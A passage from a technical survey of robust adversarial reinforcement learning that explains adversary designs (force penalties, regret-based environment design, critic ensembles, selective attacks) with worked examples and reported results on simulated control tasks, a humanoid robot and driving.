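2. Try 40 sizes, each 25% smaller than the one before.
3. Find the largest size for which the critic's prediction satisfies the rule.
4. Draw the actual size at random so that it stays within this limit 99% of the time.

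The random draw trains the critic on attacks of all sizes, but it also makes most attacks much milder than the rule allows. The average size is only about a fifth of the limit. A lower α can compensate for this.

Using a copy of the protagonist makes it harder to distinguish states that are impossible to recover from and states the protagonist has not yet learned to recover from. If a large attack leads to a recoverable state but the copy has not learned how to recover, the critic predicts a low return and the method chooses a smaller attack. The attack strength therefore depends on what the protagonist can nearly do already, rather than on what the best policy could do.

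#### Results against fixed and random sizes

Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah. They first trained a SAC policy for 20 million steps without attacks, then continued for 30 million steps with attacks on its observations. Policies trained with attacks of one fixed size coped with that size but not with much smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size uniformly at random made the policies robust to a wider range.

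Training with reward-preserving attacks at α = 0.6 did better than training with attacks of random size at every attack strength in the main test, and without an attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 all worked well. The same settings were also among the best when the attacks had random directions, so choosing the size can help even without choosing the direction. In some of these additional tests, policies trained for a particular attack size did slightly better at that size, but worse without attacks or under stronger ones.

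The evidence is still limited, since it comes from one simulated body and three training runs per setting. All the attacks falsified observations, and Schott and colleagues leave attacks on the physics for future work, although the rule should matter most for disturbances like a push on a narrow bridge.

### Charging the adversary for force

Estimating what remains achievable requires extra networks. A simpler approach is to make the adversary pay for the force it uses. Morimoto and Doya did this with a fixed penalty on the disturber's squared torque, but someone has to choose the size of that penalty. Lee and Lee avoid the choice by dividing the protagonist's total cost by the total squared force w²:

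$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t w_t^2\big]}$$

Here c is the cost at each step, such as the pole's squared angle. Suppose an adversary causes a cost of 2 with a squared force of 1, a ratio of 2. Doubling the force raises the squared force to 4. If the cost rises to 6, the ratio falls to 1.5 and the adversary does worse by pushing harder. If the extra force topples the pole and the cost rises to 10, the ratio rises to 2.5 and the adversary does better. RARL's adversary would push harder in both cases.

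The cart and pole incur some cost even when nothing disturbs them, so an adversary could make the ratio itself very large by barely pushing. In practice, Lee and Lee work with the logarithm of the ratio and add 1 to the estimated cost and the estimated squared force when they scale the updates. The adversary then gains almost nothing by reducing a force that is already small.

The penalty does not change the direction of the protagonist's updates, because the denominator depends mainly on the adversary's actions. It affects the protagonist only by changing the disturbances the protagonist encounters.

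On the double pole, policies trained this way had the lowest cost at every constant force tested. At a force of 4, they let the poles fall in 8% of episodes, compared with 54–100% for RARL, domain randomisation and the other main baselines. At a force of 6, more than the adversary could use in training, the poles fell in 78% of episodes, so the advantage had mostly gone. On the single pole, the method did worse than RARL, with about three times the cost without any force and 20% more at a force of 6.

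Lee and Lee attribute the contrast to how much damage an unrestrained adversary can do. On the single pole, the controller recovers easily and a fall does not end the episode, so restraining the adversary helps little. On the double pole, an adversary that pushes too hard can cause falls the controller cannot recover from.

### Rewarding the adversary for regret

The amount of force is only part of the problem, because even a weak adversary gains from a hopeless situation if its reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Some adversaries have other aims, such as making a robot fall. A more general alternative is to reward the adversary for the protagonist's regret, the gap between the best return possible in a situation and the return the protagonist gets there:

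$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^\theta(\pi') - V^\theta(\pi)$$

Here θ describes the situation, such as the layout of a maze, and V^θ(π) is the expected return of policy π in it. Suppose an adversary can give the protagonist one of two mazes:

| Maze | Best possible return | Protagonist's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls surround the goal completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The goal lies behind a long detour | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

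An adversary that minimises the protagonist's return chooses the first maze, where the return is 0, over the second, where it is 0.1. It keeps choosing the first maze because practice cannot raise the return there. An adversary that maximises regret chooses the second maze. Once the protagonist has learned the detour and earns 0.75 there, the regret falls to 0.05 and the adversary has to look for another maze that the protagonist could solve but does not.

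Regret therefore separates hopeless states, where it is low, from those that the protagonist has merely not learned to handle, where it is high.

The robustness objective changes accordingly. Instead of maximising the lowest return, the protagonist minimises the highest regret:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \; \text{Regret}(\pi, \theta)$$

If the possible mazes include the one with the enclosed goal, every policy has a lowest return of 0, so a skilled policy and a useless one score the same under the max-min objective but can still score differently under the minimax regret objective.

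#### PAIRED and its weaknesses

In 2020, Dennis and colleagues introduced a method for this called protagonist antagonist induced regret environment design (PAIRED). It is a form of unsupervised environment design, in which a teacher creates the situations that another agent trains in. Unlike RARL's adversary, the teacher sets up the environment before the episode and does not interfere afterwards.

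Because the best possible return is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second learner, the antagonist, in the same environments as the protagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's:

$$\text{Estimated regret} = V^\theta(\pi^A) - V^\theta(\pi^P)$$

If a maze is unsolvable, both learners fail and the teacher earns nothing. The teacher earns a reward only for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Dennis and colleagues proved that if the teacher and both learners reach an equilibrium, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy.

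*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains why practice falls short of this result. The teacher has to set more than 169 parameters to build a maze and gets feedback on them only after both learners have tried the maze. In the paper's experiments, the teacher soon stopped exploring and produced a narrow range of mazes with few walls.

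A teacher that maximises regret does not necessarily provide tasks that the protagonist can learn from, because a task can be easy for one learner and too hard for another. In a car-racing task, the protagonist fell behind the antagonist early and still could not drive a plain round track after five million steps. The antagonist could drive simple tracks that the protagonist could not, so the teacher kept earning rewards for them.

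Mediratta and colleagues' two main changes were to give the teacher and both learners a bonus for randomness, to keep them exploring, and to train the protagonist partly to imitate the antagonist. The table shows the share of the protagonist's attempts that reached the goal, averaged over 12 unfamiliar test mazes and five training runs.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
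| PAIRED with the bonus for randomness | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

Imitation helped only in combination with the bonus. Robust PLR, the last method in the table, has no learned teacher. It generates mazes at random and replays those with the highest estimated regret. In the mazes, a learned adversary did no better than this random generation followed by selection. In car racing, however, an improved version of PAIRED, in which the two learners imitated each other, clearly beat Robust PLR on tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits.

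#### Regret has to be estimated

The main objection to regret is that calculating it requires the best possible return, which is seldom known. PAIRED uses the antagonist's return instead. Since the antagonist cannot do better than the best policy, the estimated regret can be too low but never too high, apart from sampling error. For example, if the best possible return in a maze is 0.8, and the antagonist earns 0.2 and the protagonist 0.1, then the true regret is 0.7 but the estimate is 0.1. The adversary may then pass over a maze that would have been worth practising.

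Robust PLR estimates regret without a second learner. Its estimate, the positive value loss, is the average amount by which the protagonist's results exceeded its value estimates, with every shortfall counted as zero. A maze gets a high score if the protagonist sometimes does much better there than it had estimated, which suggests that it has more to learn. But if the protagonist always fails in a solvable maze and its value estimates already predict failure, the score is close to zero even though the regret is high.

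In one comparison by Mediratta and colleagues, a method that used the positive value loss to select and edit mazes did much better on three test mazes than a similar method that used the difference between two learners. The positive value loss, which takes less compute, may therefore be more useful in practice despite what it misses. Researchers have continued to look for better estimates, as in *No Regrets* (2024).

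An adversary rewarded for exact regret can still choose the wrong environments for training. Suppose a maze has two versions that look identical until the protagonist has chosen a corridor. The goal is on the left in one version and on the right in the other, and the protagonist earns 1 for choosing correctly. No policy can have an expected regret below 0.5 in both. If the protagonist has a regret of 0.3 in some other maze, the adversary keeps choosing the ambiguous pair, where practice can't help, over the maze where it could. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) points out that learning then stagnates even though the policy could still improve in other environments. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, continues to learn after this point.

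#### Goals that differ only in rare situations

Regret may also help with goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy remains skilful but pursues a substitute for the intended goal, because the two lead to similar behaviour in training. Suppose an agent has to find cheese, and the cheese is in the top right corner of 99% of the training mazes. An agent that always runs to that corner succeeds 99% of the time, so maximising the average return does little to correct it. If the cheese is usually elsewhere in deployment, the agent still runs competently to the corner and usually fails to find it.

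An adversary that maximises regret is strongly rewarded for selecting the other 1% of mazes, where the agent could earn a full reward but earns nothing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises expected return, but not when it approximately minimises the maximum expected regret. In the paper's grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced policies with the wrong goal, while regret-based methods were more resistant. These methods did not always find a minimax regret policy, however, so the proof does not guarantee that an actual training run will avoid goal misgeneralisation.

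The argument also requires that the adversary can create situations that reveal which goal the policy is pursuing. If the cheese is in the corner of every available maze, pursuing either goal gives the same regret, so the adversary cannot find a maze that distinguishes them.

### The price in ordinary performance

A protagonist trained against a worst-case adversary may perform worse when there is no attack. Li and colleagues found large losses of this kind after training PPO against the most harmful false observations, a method they call adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO). They attribute the losses to local optima. In a toy problem, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution that they could not escape through small improvements.

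This diagnosis suggests that a less extreme adversary could make the good solutions easier to reach. In bilevel ARPO (BARPO), the adversary looks for the false observation that most changes the protagonist's action probabilities, rather than the one that most lowers the return. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A large change in behaviour is often harmful, but a different false observation might do more harm.

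Changing the adversary's aim in this way raised the undisturbed return by 75% to 156% compared with ARPO, and the return under the worst attack by 4% to 209%. The full version of BARPO also includes ordinary training without attacks, so Li and colleagues added it to ARPO as well to separate the effects of the two changes. Each cell below gives the undisturbed return, followed by the lowest return across six kinds of attack.

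| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| ARPO with ordinary training | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding ordinary training to ARPO recovered most or all of the undisturbed return. On HalfCheetah and Ant, however, the return under the worst attack stayed close to 1,100, and on Ant it was lower than with ARPO alone. BARPO more than doubled the return under the worst attack on both tasks, but lowered the undisturbed return by 3% and 7%. On Hopper and Walker2d, changing the adversary's objective made a smaller difference.

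BARPO's undisturbed return was 4% lower than plain PPO's on HalfCheetah and 7% lower on Ant, but slightly higher on Walker2d and 20% higher on Hopper. Most of ARPO's loss in undisturbed return was therefore avoidable. The most damaging attack still reduced BARPO's return by 34% on HalfCheetah and 64% on Hopper.

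## Why the training can fail to settle

When an agent trains alone in a fixed environment, a small enough step along the exact gradient never lowers its return. The agent therefore cannot cycle through the same policies, since its return would have to fall at some point in the cycle. Two opposed learners have no such measure of progress. The adversary can undo the protagonist's gains on its next turn, and both may end up with the policies they started with.

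In the example of the robot in the wind, let θ be how far the robot leans north and ω how hard the wind blows from the north, with negative numbers for the south, and suppose the return is θω. At equilibrium, the robot is upright and there is no wind. If the robot starts out leaning north, the adversary blows from the south, the robot shifts to lean south, the adversary blows from the north, and so on. If the players take turns and each moves by a tenth of its gradient, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds without reaching it. If they move simultaneously, they spiral outwards, and after 1,000 rounds they are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start.

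Training can fail to settle even in a game with only one equilibrium. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a case in which the unique equilibrium is locally unstable and the learning algorithm keeps oscillating.

The adversary may also improve faster than the protagonist. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that learning to topple an unstable system is much easier than learning to balance it. In a wind-farm study, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), self-play appeared to converge with the adversary dominating the protagonist, so a flat learning curve does not prove that training has worked.

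### An example with one number per policy

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in systems simple enough to analyse exactly. In one of their examples, the state is a single number x, which the players should keep near zero or drive away from it:

$$x' = 2.7x - 0.45u - 0.15w$$

Here u is the protagonist's action, w is the adversary's, and x′ is the next state. If neither acts, x grows 2.7-fold at every step. The policies are u = −Kx and w = −Lx, so each player has only one number to learn. Substituting them gives

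$$x' = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L)\,x$$

The system is stable if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, because x then shrinks towards zero. With K = −4.6 and no adversary (L = 0), the factor is 0.63.

The protagonist tries to minimise, and the adversary to maximise, the total over all steps of

$$x^2 + u^2 - 2.0736\,w^2$$

The last term penalizes the adversary for using force, much as in Morimoto and Doya's work. At the equilibrium, K = −5.4957, L = 0.8834, and the factor is about 0.36.

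#### Improving only the adversary

Zhang, Hu and Başar first set K = −4.6 and L = 0, then kept K fixed and improved the adversary. L rose until the system became unstable. They used a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, so overly large steps were not the cause. The total costs below, calculated from the formulas above for a start at x = 1, show why this happened.

| Adversary's L | Cost against K = −4.6 | Cost against K = −5.4957 |
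|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 33 |
| 0.88 | 49 | 34 |
| 2 | 103 | 32 |
| 2.4 | 513 | 29 |

Against the equilibrium policy, the adversary loses more than it gains by pushing harder than L = 0.88. Against K = −4.6, it always gains more than it loses by pushing harder, and the cost grows without limit as L approaches 2.47, where the factor reaches 1. Beyond that point, x no longer shrinks, the total cost is no longer well defined, and learning cannot continue.

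#### Full best responses in turn

The second experiment started from K = −6.6, which withstands the worst attack. Against the adversary's best response, L = −2.56, the system stays stable, with a factor of −0.65. Zhang, Hu and Başar then froze this adversary and improved the protagonist, which moved K straight towards instability.

The charge for force explains this. The frozen adversary pushes with w = 2.56x, so its charge comes to about 13.6x² per step. Subtracting that from the protagonist's cost leaves

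$$u^2 - 12.6\,x^2$$

The protagonist now gains from a large x, because the adversary's penalty grows as x moves further from zero. The protagonist's total cost falls from 54 at K = −6.6 to 12 at K = −5 and −54 at K = −3, and it keeps falling without limit as K approaches −2.92, where the system becomes unstable. Training the protagonist fully against a frozen adversary has taught it to exploit that adversary instead of controlling the system.

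RARL's usual adversary has a fixed limit on its force and no penalty for using it, so the protagonist could not benefit in exactly this way. But the protagonist can still learn a response that works only against the frozen adversary, like the robot that leans north.

### A safe start and a double loop

K = −4.6 lacks a property that Zhang, Hu and Başar call robust stability. This property requires that the policy keep the system stable without an adversary, and that any disturbance, starting from x = 0, do less damage than the adversary's penalty for it. This is Morimoto and Doya's H-infinity requirement with κ = 1.44, since 1.44² = 2.0736.

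In this example, the most efficient attack is a push of constant size, either always in the same direction or reversing at every step. Writing a for 2.7 + 0.45K, such a push of size w brings x to a size of 0.15w/(1 − |a|), and the condition becomes

$$(1 + K^2)\left(\frac{0.15}{1 - |a|}\right)^2 < 2.0736, \qquad |a| < 1$$

The left side is 3.64 for K = −4.6, 1.88 for K = −6.6 and 1.17 at the equilibrium. Any K between about −8.22 and −3.78 is stable without an adversary, but only those between about −6.66 and −4.95 are robustly stable.

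The second experiment showed that a robustly stable start is not enough if the protagonist then learns too much against one frozen adversary. Zhang, Hu and Başar therefore propose a double loop:

1. Start with a robustly stable protagonist.
2. Train the adversary, starting from L = 0, until it has found its best response.
3. Improve the protagonist by one small step against this adversary.
4. Go back to step 2.

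The adversary responds fully after every step, so the protagonist follows the slope of its worst-case cost and cannot exploit a fixed opponent. In the example, the worst-case cost falls from 54 at K = −6.6 to 34 at the equilibrium.

If the protagonist's steps are small enough, it provably remains robustly stable throughout training and converges to the equilibrium. After N protagonist steps, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/N. The theorem applies to systems of any dimension, but it assumes linear dynamics, quadratic costs, exact gradients and a fully trained adversary at every step. The disturbance may be a nonlinear function of the state, so the final controller can tolerate some errors from treating a nonlinear machine as linear.

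None of this extends directly to a neural network that controls a walking robot. The robot's dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground, and retraining the adversary after every small update to the protagonist would take a great deal of simulation. In Zhang, Hu and Başar's simulations, versions of the algorithm that needed less computation usually converged from a robustly stable start, whether the players took turns making one update each or even updated simultaneously. But some runs with several adversary updates per protagonist update failed even from such a start, so giving the adversary more training is not always safer.

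A suitable starting policy can be found by adjusting a stable policy until it meets the condition. This worked from K = −4.6, and single alternating updates then converged quickly. The adjustment requires a way to measure how much the system amplifies disturbances.

Training the protagonist alone first, as Pan and colleagues did in the driving study, may sometimes serve the same purpose. In the example, the best policy without an adversary is K ≈ −5.20, which is robustly stable, but a protagonist that stopped learning early, at K = −4.6, would still be vulnerable. In other systems, even the best policy without an adversary may not be robustly stable.

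### Noise to escape false equilibria

Two learners can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, give the example of a protagonist that chooses θ and an adversary that chooses ω, with the return

$$J(\theta, \omega) = \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

The equilibrium is at θ = ω = 0, but both gradients are also zero wherever θω = 0.5, for instance at θ = 1 and ω = 0.5. For this ω, the return is 0.25θ² − 0.5θ, which is lowest at θ = 1, so the protagonist has stopped at its worst possible choice. Moving either way would raise its return, but its gradient there is zero, and if it drifts slightly, the adversary's response brings the pair back towards the curve θω = 0.5. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that players who follow their gradients in very small steps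 always end up on this curve if θω starts above 0.5.

Their remedy adds random noise to every update of the policy's weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon\,\xi$$

Here η is the step size, ξ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and ε sets the amount of noise, which shrinks during training. The adversary's weights receive noise too. The noise keeps the players moving even when the gradient is zero, and in the toy problem it moves them towards the equilibrium on average. In theory, the method samples from a mixed equilibrium, in which each player draws its policy at random, but in practice it averages the sampled weights to get one policy per player.

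Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their method on eight MuJoCo tasks, using Tessler and colleagues' noisy version of action interference at a strength of 0.1. After 500,000 training steps, they removed the adversary and changed the body's mass or the friction. Their method was more robust than two-player training without the method's added noise. It also succeeded on the task with a pole on a cart, where Tessler and colleagues' training had done badly.

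However, a version with noise but no adversary did about as well as, or better than, ordinary adversarial training. Much of the gain may therefore come from the noise, which makes the protagonist explore. The method also did poorly in later comparisons, scoring zero on one task in the tests of critic ensembles below.

### A limit on how much a disturbance may disrupt

Zhai and colleagues return to H-infinity control and constrain both players during training. They use a function F of the state that works like stored energy, and require that on average

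$$\mathbb{E}[F(s')] - F(s) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lambda^2 \lVert w \rVert - \lVert r \rVert\big)$$

The size of the disturbance is ‖w‖, and the size of the signal it affects is ‖r‖. The stored energy must not rise without a disturbance, and a disturbance may raise it only by a limited amount, which λ controls. Training penalises both players for breaking this rule, which pushes the protagonist towards stable behaviour and discourages the adversary from changes that would destabilise the system.

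The guarantee is weaker because a neural network has to learn F. The theorem requires F never to be negative, but the network learns F from advantage estimates, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected and are often negative. So the constraint is better understood as a penalty inspired by the theory than as proof that training stays stable.

To test the method, Zhai and colleagues trained policies with PPO and varied the masses of two body parts from 0.1 to 1.9 times normal. The table gives the number of mass combinations, out of 100, in which the policy failed less than 2% of the time.

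| Training | Pole on a cart | Double pole | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 59 | 36 | 67 | 15 |
| RARL | 73 | 41 | 83 | 20 |
| Noisy action interference | 71 | 27 | 47 | 13 |
| Domain randomisation | 78 | 33 | 84 | 22 |
| Dissipation constraint | 77 | 44 | 87 | 38 |

The constraint outperformed RARL in all four tasks and domain randomisation in three, even though domain randomisation had trained on the test masses. The improvement was greatest on Hopper, but the policy still handled fewer than half of the combinations there.

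In a second test, more directly relevant to stability, Zhai and colleagues raised the adversary's force limit in steps from 1.3 to 5.8. In both pole-balancing tasks, RARL's performance collapsed beyond a certain force, while the constrained method withstood stronger adversaries. HalfCheetah was barely affected because its body is hard to knock over. On Hopper, both methods' results fluctuated without a clear pattern.

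Another test used a simulated quadrotor with 10% random noise in its motor signals. The constrained controller overshot its target less in pitch and roll than controllers trained with plain PPO or with action interference, but all three oscillated strongly in yaw. The comparison did not include RARL, so it does not show whether the constraint improves on an ordinary adversary under random noise. On a real quadrotor, the constrained controller's tracking error was smaller than a conventional controller's in pitch and roll but larger in yaw.

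### Steadier value estimates

More recent methods try to stabilise the value estimates that guide the players. As the adversary changes, the return from each of the protagonist's actions changes too, and a critic trained on earlier episodes may be out of date. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because a single critic tends to overestimate returns. If the two critics disagree widely, the lower estimate can be far too low.

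#### An ensemble that starts optimistic

*UACER* gives each player five critics and combines their estimates as

$$Q_E = \mu_Q + \beta(n)\,\sigma_Q, \qquad \beta(n) = 0.85\,e^{-3n/N} + 0.15$$

where μ_Q is their mean, σ_Q is their standard deviation, and n counts the training iterations up to the total N. Suppose the five estimates are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation about 1.6. At the start of training, β is 1 and the combined estimate is 11.6. By the end, β has fallen to 0.19 and the estimate is 10.3. Taking the lowest would give 8 throughout.

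The early optimism encourages both players to try actions that the critics disagree about. The argument for optimism is that a protagonist under attack already struggles to find good actions, and caution can make it reject them. In the paper's experiments, three pessimistic ways of combining the critics all did worse. In the driving study, by contrast, Pan and colleagues made the protagonist cautious about uncertain actions and had only the adversary seek them out.

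The paper also proves that the combined estimate approaches the true value as training continues and the final β approaches zero. But the proof assumes that each critic is already correct on average, which is difficult to achieve when the adversary keeps changing. The proof also does not show that the two policies converge.

#### Sparing a protagonist that is already in trouble

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the ensemble, change the adversary's reward as well as the critics. Their method, RACER, gives the adversary

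$$r_A = -\big(r_P + R(s)\big)$$

where r_P is the protagonist's reward and R(s) measures how close the protagonist is to losing control. For the two-legged walker, R(s) rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, leans too far or moves too fast. The adversary therefore loses reward by keeping the protagonist in a dangerous state.

In a test on the walker, this adversary led to higher and steadier returns than one without the risk term, while an adversary that attacked harder in dangerous states made training much worse. However, with the risk term the game is no longer zero-sum, so its equilibrium lacks the usual worst-case guarantee. Like Kobayashi's LiRA, RACER also limits the policy's practice in recovering from dangerous states.

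RACER keeps SAC's two critics and its rule of using the lower estimate, but adds a penalty when the critics disagree:

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S + \delta)}\right]$$

q₀ and q₁ are the two estimates, S is their average size, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the estimates are 100 and 60, SAC uses the lower one, 60. Pulling the estimates closer reduces the underestimation without forcing the critics to be identical.

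#### What the experiments found

Both methods build on QARL, which gradually makes the adversary more rational. The experiments used simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with an adversary that applied forces to the pole or to parts of the body. Each method had five training runs per task, each lasting 200 iterations. The researchers then froze the protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The table shows the average return under this attack, with the reported spread.

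| Training | Cart-pole swing-up | Hopper-Hop | Walker-Run | Cheetah-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cart-pole balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 107 ± 183 | 14 ± 16 | 258 ± 50 | 268 ± 52 | 153 ± 112 | 498 ± 1 |
| Langevin noise | 0 ± 0 | 15 ± 14 | 233 ± 42 | 227 ± 54 | 135 ± 215 | 238 ± 180 |
| CAT | 0 ± 0 | 10 ± 10 | 229 ± 24 | 193 ± 14 | 144 ± 71 | 301 ± 21 |
| QARL | 111 ± 189 | 9 ± 8 | 254 ± 47 | 293 ± 42 | 145 ± 196 | 498 ± 1 |
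| Five critics | 335 ± 7 | 97 ± 17 | 342 ± 8 | 313 ± 30 | – | – |
| RACER | – | – | 300 ± 47 | 310 ± 27 | 190 ± 191 | 499 ± 0 |

The ensemble has a large advantage on the first three tasks. In the swing-up task, the protagonist earns a reward only once the pole is up, and the wide spreads for RARL and QARL suggest that some of their runs succeeded while others failed completely. The ensemble's runs were much more consistent.

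RACER's gains are smaller. On Hopper-Stand, its 37-point lead over RARL is well within the spread, and on cart-pole balance three methods score almost the same. Wu and colleagues did not compare RACER with the ensemble, but the two papers report identical baseline results on the two tasks they share, so a rough comparison is possible. The ensemble scores higher on Walker-Run, and there is almost no difference on Cheetah-Run. One paper labels the spreads as standard errors and the other labels the same spreads as standard deviations, which makes it harder to judge how certain any of these differences are.

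The evidence for the consistency penalty alone is also weak. On Walker-Run, the average return in the final robustness tests was 214 without the penalty, 264 with a weight of 0.0001, 205 with 0.001, and 216 with 0.01. With spreads of about 50, these differences could be largely due to chance.

*UACER* also measured stability directly, as the average percentage by which performance fell from one evaluation to the next.

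| Training | Cart-pole swing-up | Walker-Run | Hopper-Hop | Cheetah-Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no adversary | 61% | 3.4% | 33% | 4.5% |
| RARL | 56% | 3.9% | 30% | 6.9% |
| QARL | 36% | 4.5% | 36% | 8.7% |
| Five critics | 17% | 1.7% | 28% | 7.7% |

The ensemble had the smallest drops on three tasks. But SAC without an adversary fluctuated about as much as RARL on those tasks, so most of the instability there may come from the difficulty of the task or from SAC itself. The ensemble might therefore help an ordinary SAC agent just as much. The experiments did not test that combination, so we can't tell from them whether the ensemble helps by improving the critics or by stabilizing the contest between the policy and the adversary.

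Both papers also tested the protagonists without an adversary over a range of masses, frictions and similar properties, and the new method had the best average in every task. Neither paper tested the protagonists under random forces or included policies trained with them for comparison. The results therefore show that adversarial training can be made more reliable, but not whether the improved version is worth the extra effort over random perturbation.

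## Use on robots, vehicles and language-model agents

Developers of legged robots commonly train with domain randomisation, so an adversary is useful to them only if it works better than that. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025; also known as *Keep on Going*) compares the two in simulation and on a real humanoid. The studies of driving and language-model agents below have no baseline trained with random disturbances, so they cannot show how much of the benefit comes from choosing disturbances well.

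### Selective attacks on a humanoid robot

The robot was a Unitree G1, which has 29 joints. Some policies learned to walk over rough ground at a commanded speed, using a laser scanner to map the ground around the robot. Others learned to imitate recorded human movements, including dances.

The adversary could falsify the robot's observations and alter its actions and joint torques. The adversary and the robot's policy took turns training, as in RARL, but the policy had already learned to move before the first attack.

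Zhang and colleagues left the zero-sum game because it does not guarantee that the attacker keeps improving. If the attacker stays weak, the policy learns to resist only weak attacks. They therefore gave the adversary a reward for safety failures:

$$R_{\text{adv}} = c_1 \mathbf{1}_{\text{fall}} + c_2(\theta_r^2 + \theta_p^2) + c_3(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_4 v_z^2$$

The first term rewards the adversary when the robot falls. The others reward it when the robot leans sideways or forwards (θ), tips quickly (ω) or moves up or down (v_z), and the constants c set their weights. The adversary maximises its own expected return minus the robot's, so it also gains when the robot earns less.

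The robot's reward also depends on keeping to the commanded speed and moving smoothly. A zero-sum adversary could therefore gain by making the robot walk slightly too slowly, whereas the safety reward trains the adversary to cause falls. RACER made the opposite change to its adversary's reward, and both methods lose the guarantee of a zero-sum equilibrium.

#### Choosing when to attack

At each step, the adversary also decides whether to attack, and each attack subtracts a fixed penalty λ from its reward. With λ = 0.1, attacking for 50 steps incurs a total penalty of 5, so it is worthwhile only if the attacks gain the adversary more than 5 in reward.

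Zhang and colleagues had two reasons for this penalty. Most of a constant attack happens while the robot is stable. It also trains the robot to always move cautiously instead of correcting its particular weaknesses.

The penalty on attacks worked as intended. In one example, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground, then used a few attacks to make it fall as it was about to climb stairs. The adversary also attacked more often on difficult terrain and during dances. For the imitation task, a λ of about 0.1 gave the best results. Lower values led to many untargeted attacks, and higher values led to too few attacks for the policy to learn from.

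#### Results in simulation and on the robot

The main baseline trained with random disturbances to the same quantities that the adversary attacked. In simulation, its success rate fell from 94.4% under random disturbances to 0% under a trained attacker. The success rate of the policy trained against the adversary fell only from 97.4% to 95.7%, but that policy had the advantage of training against the same kind of attacker.

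Selective training did not make undisturbed walking worse. The average error in walking speed was 0.195 m/s, compared with 0.206 m/s for domain randomisation. As the attack limits increased, undisturbed performance declined, but more slowly than it did when training with constant attacks. Constant attacks eventually made undisturbed performance worse than domain randomisation did.

On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues tested each walking policy 20 times on each kind of terrain.

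| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Selective adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

In total, the robot succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts with the policy trained using domain randomisation and 90 of 100 with the policy trained against the adversary. The difference on grass is only three attempts, but the results on slopes and stairs are harder to explain by chance. The robot also completed a 48-second dance with the adversary-trained policy, but lost its balance after 26 seconds with the baseline.

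These tests are more direct evidence for adversarial training than most simulated results, because no adversary attacked the real robot and the baseline had trained on the same kinds of disturbance. However, the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. The adversarial training also began from an already trained policy, so the additional training may explain part of the gain.

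### Driving against realistic traffic

For a self-driving car, the disturbances can come from other road users. An adversary that controls another vehicle could ram the car, but this would teach the car little about ordinary traffic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which keeps the adversary's driving close to how people drive.

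Each training episode begins with a scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. A simulator replays the scene, except that the protagonist drives one car and the adversary chooses the path of another. The game is zero-sum, so the adversary benefits from anything that lowers the protagonist's return, including lost progress.

#### How the realism constraint works

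A generator trained on recorded traffic estimates how likely each path Y is in a given scene. In theory, the best adversary within the constraint chooses paths with probability

$$p_{\text{adv}}(Y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{traffic}}(Y)\, \exp\!\big(-J(\pi, Y)/\tau\big)$$

where J(π, Y) is the protagonist's return when the other car follows Y. This resembles QARL's formula, but with an extra term for realism. At a high temperature τ, the adversary drives like ordinary traffic instead of choosing uniformly at random.

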